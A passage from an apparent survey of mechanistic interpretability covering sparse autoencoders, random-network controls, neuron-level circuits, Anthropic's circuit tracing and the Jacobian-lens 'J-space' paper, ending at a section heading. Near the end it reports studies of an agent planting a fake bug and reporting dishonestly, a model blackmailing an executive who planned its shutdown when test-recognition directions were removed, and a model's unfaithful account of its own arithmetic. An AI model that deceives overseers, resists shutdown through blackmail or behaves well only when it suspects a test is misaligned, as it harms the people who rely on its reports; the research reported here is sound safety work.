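The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the original vector. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Researchers don't specify in advance which features the autoencoder should find. As *Methodological disaster zone* explains, the method assumes that a network stores at least some of its features as directions that may overlap, and that the autoencoder can separate them.

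To interpret a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model writes a label for what the passages have in common. The researchers can then check whether the label predicts where else the feature is active, or add the feature's direction to the model's activations and see how the output changes.

In 2023, Anthropic's researchers broke down the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA, legal language and Hebrew script. People found these features far easier to interpret than the neurons. Other groups soon applied the method to much larger models.

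However, a feature can be easy to label even if the model doesn't use it. In the gene patent example, describing (0.5, 0.87) exactly with the three original directions takes two of them, each at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the dictionary has room for another direction, the autoencoder can add one for "DNA with legal language" at (0.5, 0.87) and describe the same vector with one feature, for a penalty of λ. The autoencoder can therefore lower the penalty by including the combination, even if the model represents DNA and legal language only separately. Researchers also find that a larger dictionary splits one feature into several narrower ones, and that a general feature can be inactive in cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for capital cities might not activate for Paris because Paris has its own feature.

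Dictionaries also leave things out. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated in 2024 that when researchers replaced one layer's activations with an autoencoder's best reconstruction, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The dictionary was evidently missing something the model used. Training also puts little pressure on an autoencoder to keep a signal as weak as Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature, because leaving it out barely affects the reconstruction.

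### Features in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionary features reveal what a model has learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the activation vector had numbers, and used 32 features at a time.

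A language model then wrote a label for each of 100 features per dictionary. To score the labels, Heap and colleagues highlighted words in sample texts and asked the language model to pick out the samples in which the highlighted words activated the feature. Labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained network in the larger models, but worse in the smallest ones.

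Heap and colleagues also ran a control to check that labels could score poorly. They kept the trained weights but replaced the initial vector for each token with new random numbers every time the token occurred. The labels then scored close to chance.

The control suggests where the random networks' features come from. In an ordinary random network, the word "cricket" starts with the same vector wherever it occurs. Random weights scramble that vector, but they scramble it in the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a "cricket" feature. More generally, if the inputs are sums of sparse features, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, then multiplying them by any table of weights *W* gives

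$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions change from *D* to *WD*, but the sparse features **z** stay the same. In a toy simulation with three features in two dimensions, this structure was still visible even after a random nonlinear network had transformed the data.

Other measurements did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract things, whereas in the random models most features responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score for the labels is not evidence of learned computation, because a network that has learned nothing can get the same score. They do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

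### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects results of this kind. It takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity was related to the emotions in the photographs. The scanner had measured so many small regions that some were bound to match the photographs by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

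In interpretability, a "dead salmon" is an explanation that a method returns for a network known to lack the relevant mechanism. The paper cites examples for most of the field's methods. Maps of which pixels matter to an image classifier can still look plausible after the classifier's weights are randomised. Probes recover grammatical information from random networks. Circuit searches find explanations of random toy networks, and Sutter and colleagues showed that causal abstraction with unrestricted mappings can do the same for random language models.

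The usual correction for making many comparisons is not enough to remove most of these. An untrained network really does carry information about its input, so a probe can beat guessing by a wide margin and still reveal nothing that the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends comparing a result with the same analysis of many randomised networks. If *B* is the number of randomised networks, and *n* of them score at least as well as the trained one, the probability of such a result by chance is estimated as

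$$p = \frac{1+n}{B+1}$$

With 100 randomised networks, the trained network must beat at least 96 of them to get below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Better than guessing? | Better than 100 randomised networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | At every layer | At no layer |
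| A word's part of speech | BERT | At every layer | In the middle layers |
| A place's latitude and longitude | Pythia, 160 million weights | At every layer | By the last layers |

A test on places with BERT, an older language model from Google, shows why doing better than guessing is too easy a standard for a probe. Before the first layer, a probe could already explain about 45% of the variance in the places' locations from the initial token vectors. The trained layers raised this figure slightly. When the experimenters randomised everything except the token vectors, the layers lowered it to about 38%. Most of what the probe found was therefore already in the token vectors.

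A layer that fails this test may still contain the information, but we can't tell from a successful probe whether the layer computed it or only passed it on. Even when a probe does better on the model than on random networks, the model may never use what the probe reads, which is the problem Ritchie and colleagues described.

### Dictionaries on practical tasks

Dictionary features might still be worth having if they helped with practical work. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether they helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the detector's training data. Classifiers limited to a few dictionary features did worse on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary probe trained on the model's raw activations, and the team made research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron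 Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies in which methods trained on labelled examples beat dictionaries.

These tests favour the probe, because the experimenters know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. A dictionary might be more useful for finding a concept that nobody had thought to look for. But the results undermine the argument that a dictionary's features are the model's own units. If they were, a few of them should have been enough to detect a concept reliably in new situations.

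### The return to neurons

The neurons in most current language models are slightly more complicated than the units described earlier. Each calculates two weighted sums of its input vector **x** and multiplies them, after putting one of them through a function *g* that is close to zero for negative totals:

$$h = g(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

The factor with *g* works as a gate. When it is open, the activation *h* can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the other factor. Researchers call these two cases the neuron's *poles* and interpret them separately. The neuron adds *h***w** to the token's vector, where **w** is the same list of numbers for every input.

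Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons it takes to control a behaviour. They used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which Llama-3.1-8B has to choose between "have" and "has". They estimated each neuron's contribution to the choice, kept the neurons with the largest contributions, and fixed the others at their average activations. If *m* is the model's preference for the correct verb, the *faithfulness* of a circuit is

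$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If the preference is 5 for the whole model, 1 for nothing and 4.6 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9. With about 200 neurons, it was nearly perfect. Disabling those neurons and leaving the rest alone also removed almost all of the preference. Circuits made of dictionary features were no smaller.

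Earlier comparisons favoured dictionaries partly because they used the wrong numbers to represent neurons. They treated each number in the feed-forward step's output as a neuron, but that output is the sum of every neuron's *h***w**, so each number mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer. Circuits built from these numbers had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from the activations *h*. A more accurate way of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap between neurons and dictionaries.

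Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, audited what neurons respond to in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata also re-examined the image network that had persuaded many people of superposition, and attributes its confusing last layer to flaws in the network's design. With an improved design but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions used broader categories, such as a single neuron for all kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together.

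In November 2026 Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, published more systematic tests of another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The model is a *mixture of experts*. Its feed-forward neurons are divided into many groups, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero for every token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its few strongest activations.

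They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later neurons responded to it, and grouped cases in which these connections were similar. Most neurons had a single group or one that was overwhelmingly important. Finally, they used AI agents to run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Given only the description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
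- When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted the strong activations that its description predicted, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair.
- The agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The repair test answers the dead salmon objection more convincingly than the other two tests. A description of a neuron in a random network might also predict when the neuron fires, but replacing the neuron's activity with those predictions could not restore an ability the network never had.

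In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute instead of what makes them fire. They interpreted each neuron's vector **w** with the Jacobian lens, a method that shows which concepts a model is representing partway through its layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, 2026). One neuron in Llama fires on text about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

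### What counts as one job?

Whether 90% of neurons have one job depends on what counts as a job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron, and not this history, might count two unrelated jobs instead of one. Cammarata calls this kind of growth recursive generalisation and thinks it explains most of the remaining cases that look polysemantic.

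A missing concept can also make a neuron with one function seem to have several. A commenter on Chan's article imagined a researcher who had never heard of entropy studying a neuron that measures it. The neuron becomes more active when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it is polysemantic. It is just as easy to mistake several functions for one, because a researcher determined to find a single label can usually think of one broad enough to cover them all. The tests of whether descriptions predict anything therefore matter more than the percentage. Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough guide and says it depends on the choice of threshold.

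A threshold that excludes weak activations can make a neuron look more specific than it is. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* but also responds weakly to text about other voyages or steam engines. Tigges and colleagues' pruning test gives some justification for ignoring weak activations, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, LessWrong, 2026) shows that the result depends on the model and the method of counting. The model in the pruning test also has an expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. If that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the same rise in loss.

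The same study applied this limit to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even if each neuron has a clear label, nobody could read 286,000 labels to learn why a model produced one word.

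Labels also depend on the texts that researchers choose. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of the same neuron changed when researchers switched to a different collection of text, because its strongest examples were different. In a mixture of experts, the router also selects which tokens each neuron receives. If it sends mostly computer code to one expert, a neuron there may look like a detector of a specific kind of code because it receives little else. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their selectivity came from the sorting. The result may differ for the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, because its router depends less on which token it receives.

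Good results for current models may not hold for every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on the directions along which activity varied most. This fits Cammarata's view that older designs had messier neurons, but it means researchers have to check each new design.

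Finding that every neuron has exactly one job would not disprove superposition either. Llama's 460,000 neurons all add their vectors to a list of only 4,096 numbers for each token. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be perpendicular to one another, so many of the neurons' vectors must overlap. The new evidence contradicts the narrower claim that networks usually use the same neuron for unrelated things because they have too few neurons.

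Neurons are no better than dictionaries at detecting harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that individual neurons detect it better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But neurons worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour, and researchers can use them without training a second network.

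### From a job to an operation

A label such as "fires on legal language" identifies a neuron's content at best. It does not identify an operation, because it leaves out what the neuron does with that content. For example, an automated description of when the John neuron fires did not mention the name John, although the neuron's contribution is to add that name.

Together, the two halves do form a small operation. The neuron detects certain contexts and adds a fixed vector that makes "John" more likely. If later parts of the model use that vector, this step turns one representation into another. The neuron can also fire wrongly, for instance in a passage about Luke's Gospel, so it meets the condition that Bechtel and Egan set for representations.

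To explain a behaviour, we have to show how such steps combine. Every transistor in the MOS 6502 only switches a current, but knowing this did not lead Jonas and Kording to the chip's adders or its cycle of instructions. The network that adds on a clock face is a closer comparison. Someone who did not know about the circle would see no relation between the pairs of numbers that activate one of its neurons. No single neuron doubles the angle, since that operation appears only in the sum of many neurons' outputs.

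Arora and colleagues came closer to finding operations in Llama by testing groups of neurons. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons that contributed to the answer, "Austin". They chose 23 of them by reading their labels and sorted these into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state, as we would expect if it first works out the state and then uses it to find the capital. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

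These experiments identify two operations, going from a city to its state and from the state to its capital, and locate some of the neurons involved. The labels alone would not have been enough, because the "state" group had an equally sensible label, but changing that group did not change the model's top answer. The explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

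## From parts to explanations of what a language model does

Someone who asks why a language model answered "Austin" wants to know the steps that led to the answer, which a list of labelled neurons does not provide. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model's parts affect one another as it responds to a single prompt. In July 2026 its researchers published a different kind of explanation, based on the concepts available to a model for reasoning and speech. Meanwhile, some prominent researchers gave up on explaining a large model completely.

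### Drawing a graph for one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to do the work of the model's feed-forward steps. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector that the model has already computed. A transcoder instead takes the vector that goes into a feed-forward step and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for the neurons. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

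$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = f(E^{\ell}\mathbf{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} D^{k\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{k}$$

Here **x** is the input at layer ℓ, **a** lists the activations of that layer's features, and **ŷ** is the predicted output. *E* and *D* are tables of weights, and *f* sets any activation below a threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises using many features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

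Replacing all the neurons with these features gives only a rough copy of the model. In an 18-layer test model, the best copy chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To explain one particular answer, the researchers therefore correct the copy for that prompt:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token's vector draws on earlier ones.
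2. They run the copy with those patterns held fixed. Wherever the transcoder's prediction is off, they add an *error node* that makes up the difference. On this prompt, the copy now matches the original exactly.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying the first feature's activation by the weight between the two.
4. They remove whatever hardly affects the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
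5. They sort the remaining features by hand into groups, such as "Texas" or "say a capital", and draw arrows between the groups.
6. They suppress a group in the original model and check whether the other groups and the answer change as the arrows predict.

With attention fixed, the contributions in step 3 add up. Suppose a feature receives 2 × 0.5 from one earlier feature, 1 × (−0.3) from another and 0.2 from an error node. Its total input is 0.9, and the graph explains all of it except the 0.2 from the error node.

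*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One graph shows how the model found a rhyme. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers could change the last word by intervening on these features at the line break, but the same intervention at any other token had no effect. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

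### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The graph for "36+59=" has two main paths. In one, features for rough sizes lead to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to "the sum is near 92". In the other, features for the last digits lead to "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

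The features for particular pairs, which work like entries in a memorised addition table, are necessary because of how a single feature works. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Write *p* for what the first number contributes to the total and *q* for what the second contributes, and count the feature as active when the total is positive. For any such feature,

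$$(p_1+q_4)+(p_2+q_3) = (p_1+q_3)+(p_2+q_4)$$

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left-hand side is positive, so at least one of the totals on the right must be positive too. The feature is then also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. So recognising every pair that adds up to 5 takes more than one step. Some features have to recognise particular pairs first, and later features can then combine the pairs that have the same sum.

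Interventions mostly supported the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the path for the last digit collapsed, but the estimate of the size stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9, as if the model had counted the remaining 9 twice. If so, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the separation into two paths more strongly than any exact account of the arithmetic within them.

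The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In one example, the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the correct year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature takes part in an operation, since the same replacement had the expected effect even where the text didn't present an arithmetic problem.

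Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is the method schools teach, but the graph for the same conversation contained the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to add by training on the answers.

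The graph doesn't completely rule out a carry, because an error node could contain one. But the model's description of its method is poor evidence that it uses that method. The model's errors would be better evidence. A person who forgets to carry gets 85, which is too low, whereas a system that combines a last digit with an estimate should usually get the last digit right but may be ten too high or ten too low.

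The two-path account may also not be the only correct description. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, much as Feucht and colleagues found in Llama. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features show the same method at high and low precision, although some important features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit a wave description.

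### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are from that quarter, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Error nodes are part of the problem. They contribute to later features, but nothing in the graph leads to them, so any path traced back to one stops there. Gaps also accumulate along a path. If features account for 80% of the input at each of two steps, only 64% of the effect can be traced through both. In one example, features supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt.

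Error nodes matter most for unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* also notes that error nodes often have a substantial effect on complex or rare prompts. This limits the graphs' use for safety, because people who try to misuse a model often write unusual prompts.

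Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular words. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed the earlier "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because of the letter B, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to explain attention patterns by the features that produce them, and added this information to the graphs.

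The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one can be crucial. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replies with an apology for not knowing. Features for "can't answer" are active by default in such conversations, and features for familiar people suppress them. The model answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, a cause that the graph omits. Lindsey and colleagues found this by comparing the two prompts. When they then strengthened the features for familiar people in the Batkin prompt, the model replied with a made-up sport.

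A more basic worry is that the graph maps onto the parts of the copy rather than the model's, because the transcoder might reproduce the model's activations in a different way. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The researchers conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level. By the mechanists' mapping test, a graph is therefore a hypothesis about the model, and the interventions in step 6 confirm some parts of it.

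Several groups outside Anthropic have built their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings, according to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability tools.

### Words a model is ready to say

Even after pruning, a graph can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* leaves most of these out and asks which concepts a model can report, hold in mind and reason with, as psychologists do with people.

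The paper borrows from *global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who developed a version of the theory based on neurons, describe the brain as a collection of specialised processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, that work quickly and largely independently. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace, where many of these processors can use it. You need the workspace to plan a shopping trip, for example, but not to adjust your posture.

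To look for something similar in Claude, the Anthropic researchers developed the *Jacobian lens*. It shows which words an internal state would tend to make the model say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a tiny change to one token's vector, **h**, would change the model's final vectors for that token and all later ones. They average the result over positions in 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\, \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial\, \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

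Multiplying a vector from layer ℓ by this table converts it into the form of the model's final vectors. The model's own last step then turns the result into a score for every word or word fragment, and the researchers read the highest-scoring ones.

The averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from effects specific to one text. Suppose pushing the activity in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 3, 1 and 2 in three texts, and changes the score for "Tuesday" by 3, −1 and −2. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens associates the direction with "spider" and not with "Tuesday", even though the score for "Tuesday" rose in the first text.

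In the middle layers, about 25 of these word directions are typically active at once. Together they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activity. The researchers call this part of the activity the J-space.

### Tests of report, control and reasoning

To test whether the J-space affects what the model reports, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model said "Rugby". This isn't surprising, since the lens looks for directions that affect words. A second experiment was more informative because the researchers built representations of concepts without using the lens. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping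 it brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

To test control, they asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange", though the copied text didn't mention fruit. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. A topic appeared most often when they told the model to think about it, less often when they told the model to ignore it, and least often when they didn't mention it. Similarly, people told not to think of a white bear have trouble avoiding the thought.

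The tests of reasoning used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, a swap produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts worked only at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which we would expect if the model uses "spider" to find "8", but not if the spider direction simply contains some of the representation of 8.

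If the J-space is like a workspace, one representation in it should serve many purposes. The researchers swapped the representation of one country, month, animal or number for another and tested the effect on 16 questions, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The correct new answer was the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps of countries worked best and swaps of numbers worst. These results support the workspace idea less strongly than the examples alone would suggest, although many failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected.

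The strongest evidence comes from tasks that use the same information in different ways. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the model has at least two routes for using a fact, one for automatic language processing and one for report and flexible reasoning.

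Removing the ten strongest word directions at each token gave a similar result. With the heaviest version of this removal, the model could still classify a text's sentiment and answer multiple-choice factual questions, but it got almost none of the two-step questions right. The removal reduced performance on maths problems less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

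Unlike many decoding studies, these experiments show that the model uses the information, not just that a researcher can read it. They also illustrate Lampinen and colleagues' warning about weak signals, because a method that kept only the largest patterns of activity might have discarded the J-space as noise.

The account also led to a new prediction that if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say in a situation should change what it does there. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They then tested it without interruptions, on tasks in which an agent had failed to find a software bug, planted a fake one and had to report its progress. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dishonesty of the reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed directions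 for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", dishonesty rose to 0.22. In a second test, with role-played deception, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

Researchers can also use the lens to find what a model represents but leaves out of its output. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the directions for such words. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, though even after the removal it refused on ethical grounds in most runs.

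### How far the analogy with the brain goes

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark because it provides a mechanistic and testable version of their hypothesis. In their commentary, they also examine where the parallel fails, and the Anthropic paper lists several differences.

In the brain, signals travel in loops that can keep a thought going for as long as necessary. A transformer's layers run once per token, in order, with no loops. Successive layers can do the same work as repeated passes through a loop, but only up to the model's fixed number of layers. To continue a computation for longer, the model has to output words and take them back as input. However, attention gives it access to everything it computed at earlier tokens, whereas human working memory fades within seconds. The researchers also did not show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised processors,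 which is a central part of the theory.

Workspace theorists expect "ignition", a sudden commitment to one interpretation of an ambiguous stimulus. The model showed something like this, more than its architecture would suggest. The researchers blended the initial vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activity varied smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, where the J-space starts to have meaningful content, the activity switched abruptly from representing one country to representing the other when the blend passed a threshold.

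The lens can only identify concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It also gives an unordered list, so "dog", "man" and "bites" would not show who bit whom, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a theory of mind had to explain. The model may keep track of such roles in some way that the lens doesn't show. The researchers also don't know what makes a concept enter the J-space, so they can describe its contents and effects but not the mechanism behind its main operation.

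*Access* consciousness means that information is available for reasoning and speech, and the paper claims only to have found something with that function. It takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences, and its findings don't settle the question.

### Does a capable network have a short description?

The graphs and the lens each explain a small part of what a model does. Some researchers doubt that anyone could put such parts together into an understanding of the whole. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a programmer can use less than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights.

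They explain the difference by *compressibility*, which is how far one can shorten a description without losing what matters. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found anything like this for Go. Even if we count only plausible games, with 800 moves and 100 options for each, there are

$$100^{800} = 10^{1600}$$

of them. A rule that eliminated half would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. People have written Go manuals for centuries, and however many of their rules a player learns, the remaining ones still matter.

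Lillicrap and Kording expect a network that can do many things to be even harder to compress, because most of its information comes from a complicated world. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that children and clowns often hold them. We couldn't work this out from any general principle. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise studying the network's architecture, goal and learning rule, which can be described briefly. They give neuroscientists the same advice about brains.

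Some people hope for an intermediate description like the one physicists have for a gas, whose temperature and pressure summarize the movements of many molecules. Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison is misleading because gas molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may be different and may carry traces of experiences from long ago.

This argument is strong against the idea that a short description could be enough to rebuild the whole network, but weaker against explanations of particular abilities. Knowing everything about balloons may take megabytes, but a model may look up a fact and use it in a second step the same way for balloons and spiders. The training recipe also can't answer many questions people ask. You can't tell from Claude's training code that Claude adds by combining an estimate with a last digit. Small networks with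 nearly the same design and task can learn measurably different ways of adding on a clock face, and rats with the same training select evidence at different speeds. Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may one day understand a trained network, and suggest looking for a proof if such understanding is impossible.

### The case against starting from the parts

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticise mechanistic interpretability more broadly in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather, and that meteorologists don't forecast by tracking molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain its behaviour, they say, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Any explanation short enough to read must leave out rare cases, which are often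 the dangerous ones.

They also point to the field's record, including pixel maps that look much the same for randomised networks as for trained ones, and neuron labels that change depending on the collection of text used. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts that a 70-billion-weight model used for one task, and those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the returns so far to be "roughly nonexistent".

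Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, with patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic units. Barack and Krakauer's Hopfieldian view of the brain has a similar starting point. As evidence, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the fact that models often keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove whole layers. That alone doesn't show that the parts are uninformative. Engineers know what each transistor does in the chip Jonas and Kording studied, yet nearly half of the transistors could fail without stopping any of the three games.

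Comparing terabytes with a paragraph has the same weakness as the argument from Go, since a short explanation of one behaviour needn't contain the rest of the model. The point about rare cases is harder to answer. The request in scrambled capitals was one, and the graph failed on it. An explanation that works for typical prompts can be good science without justifying trust in a model for something dangerous.

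Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in May 2025, before the new results on neurons and the workspace paper. The later work is evidence against the claim that the field produces nothing, but it partly supports their preference for higher-level units. The word directions in the J-space are patterns across many numbers, and the researchers found out what these directions do without tracing the neurons that produce them.

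### Why DeepMind's team changed its aims

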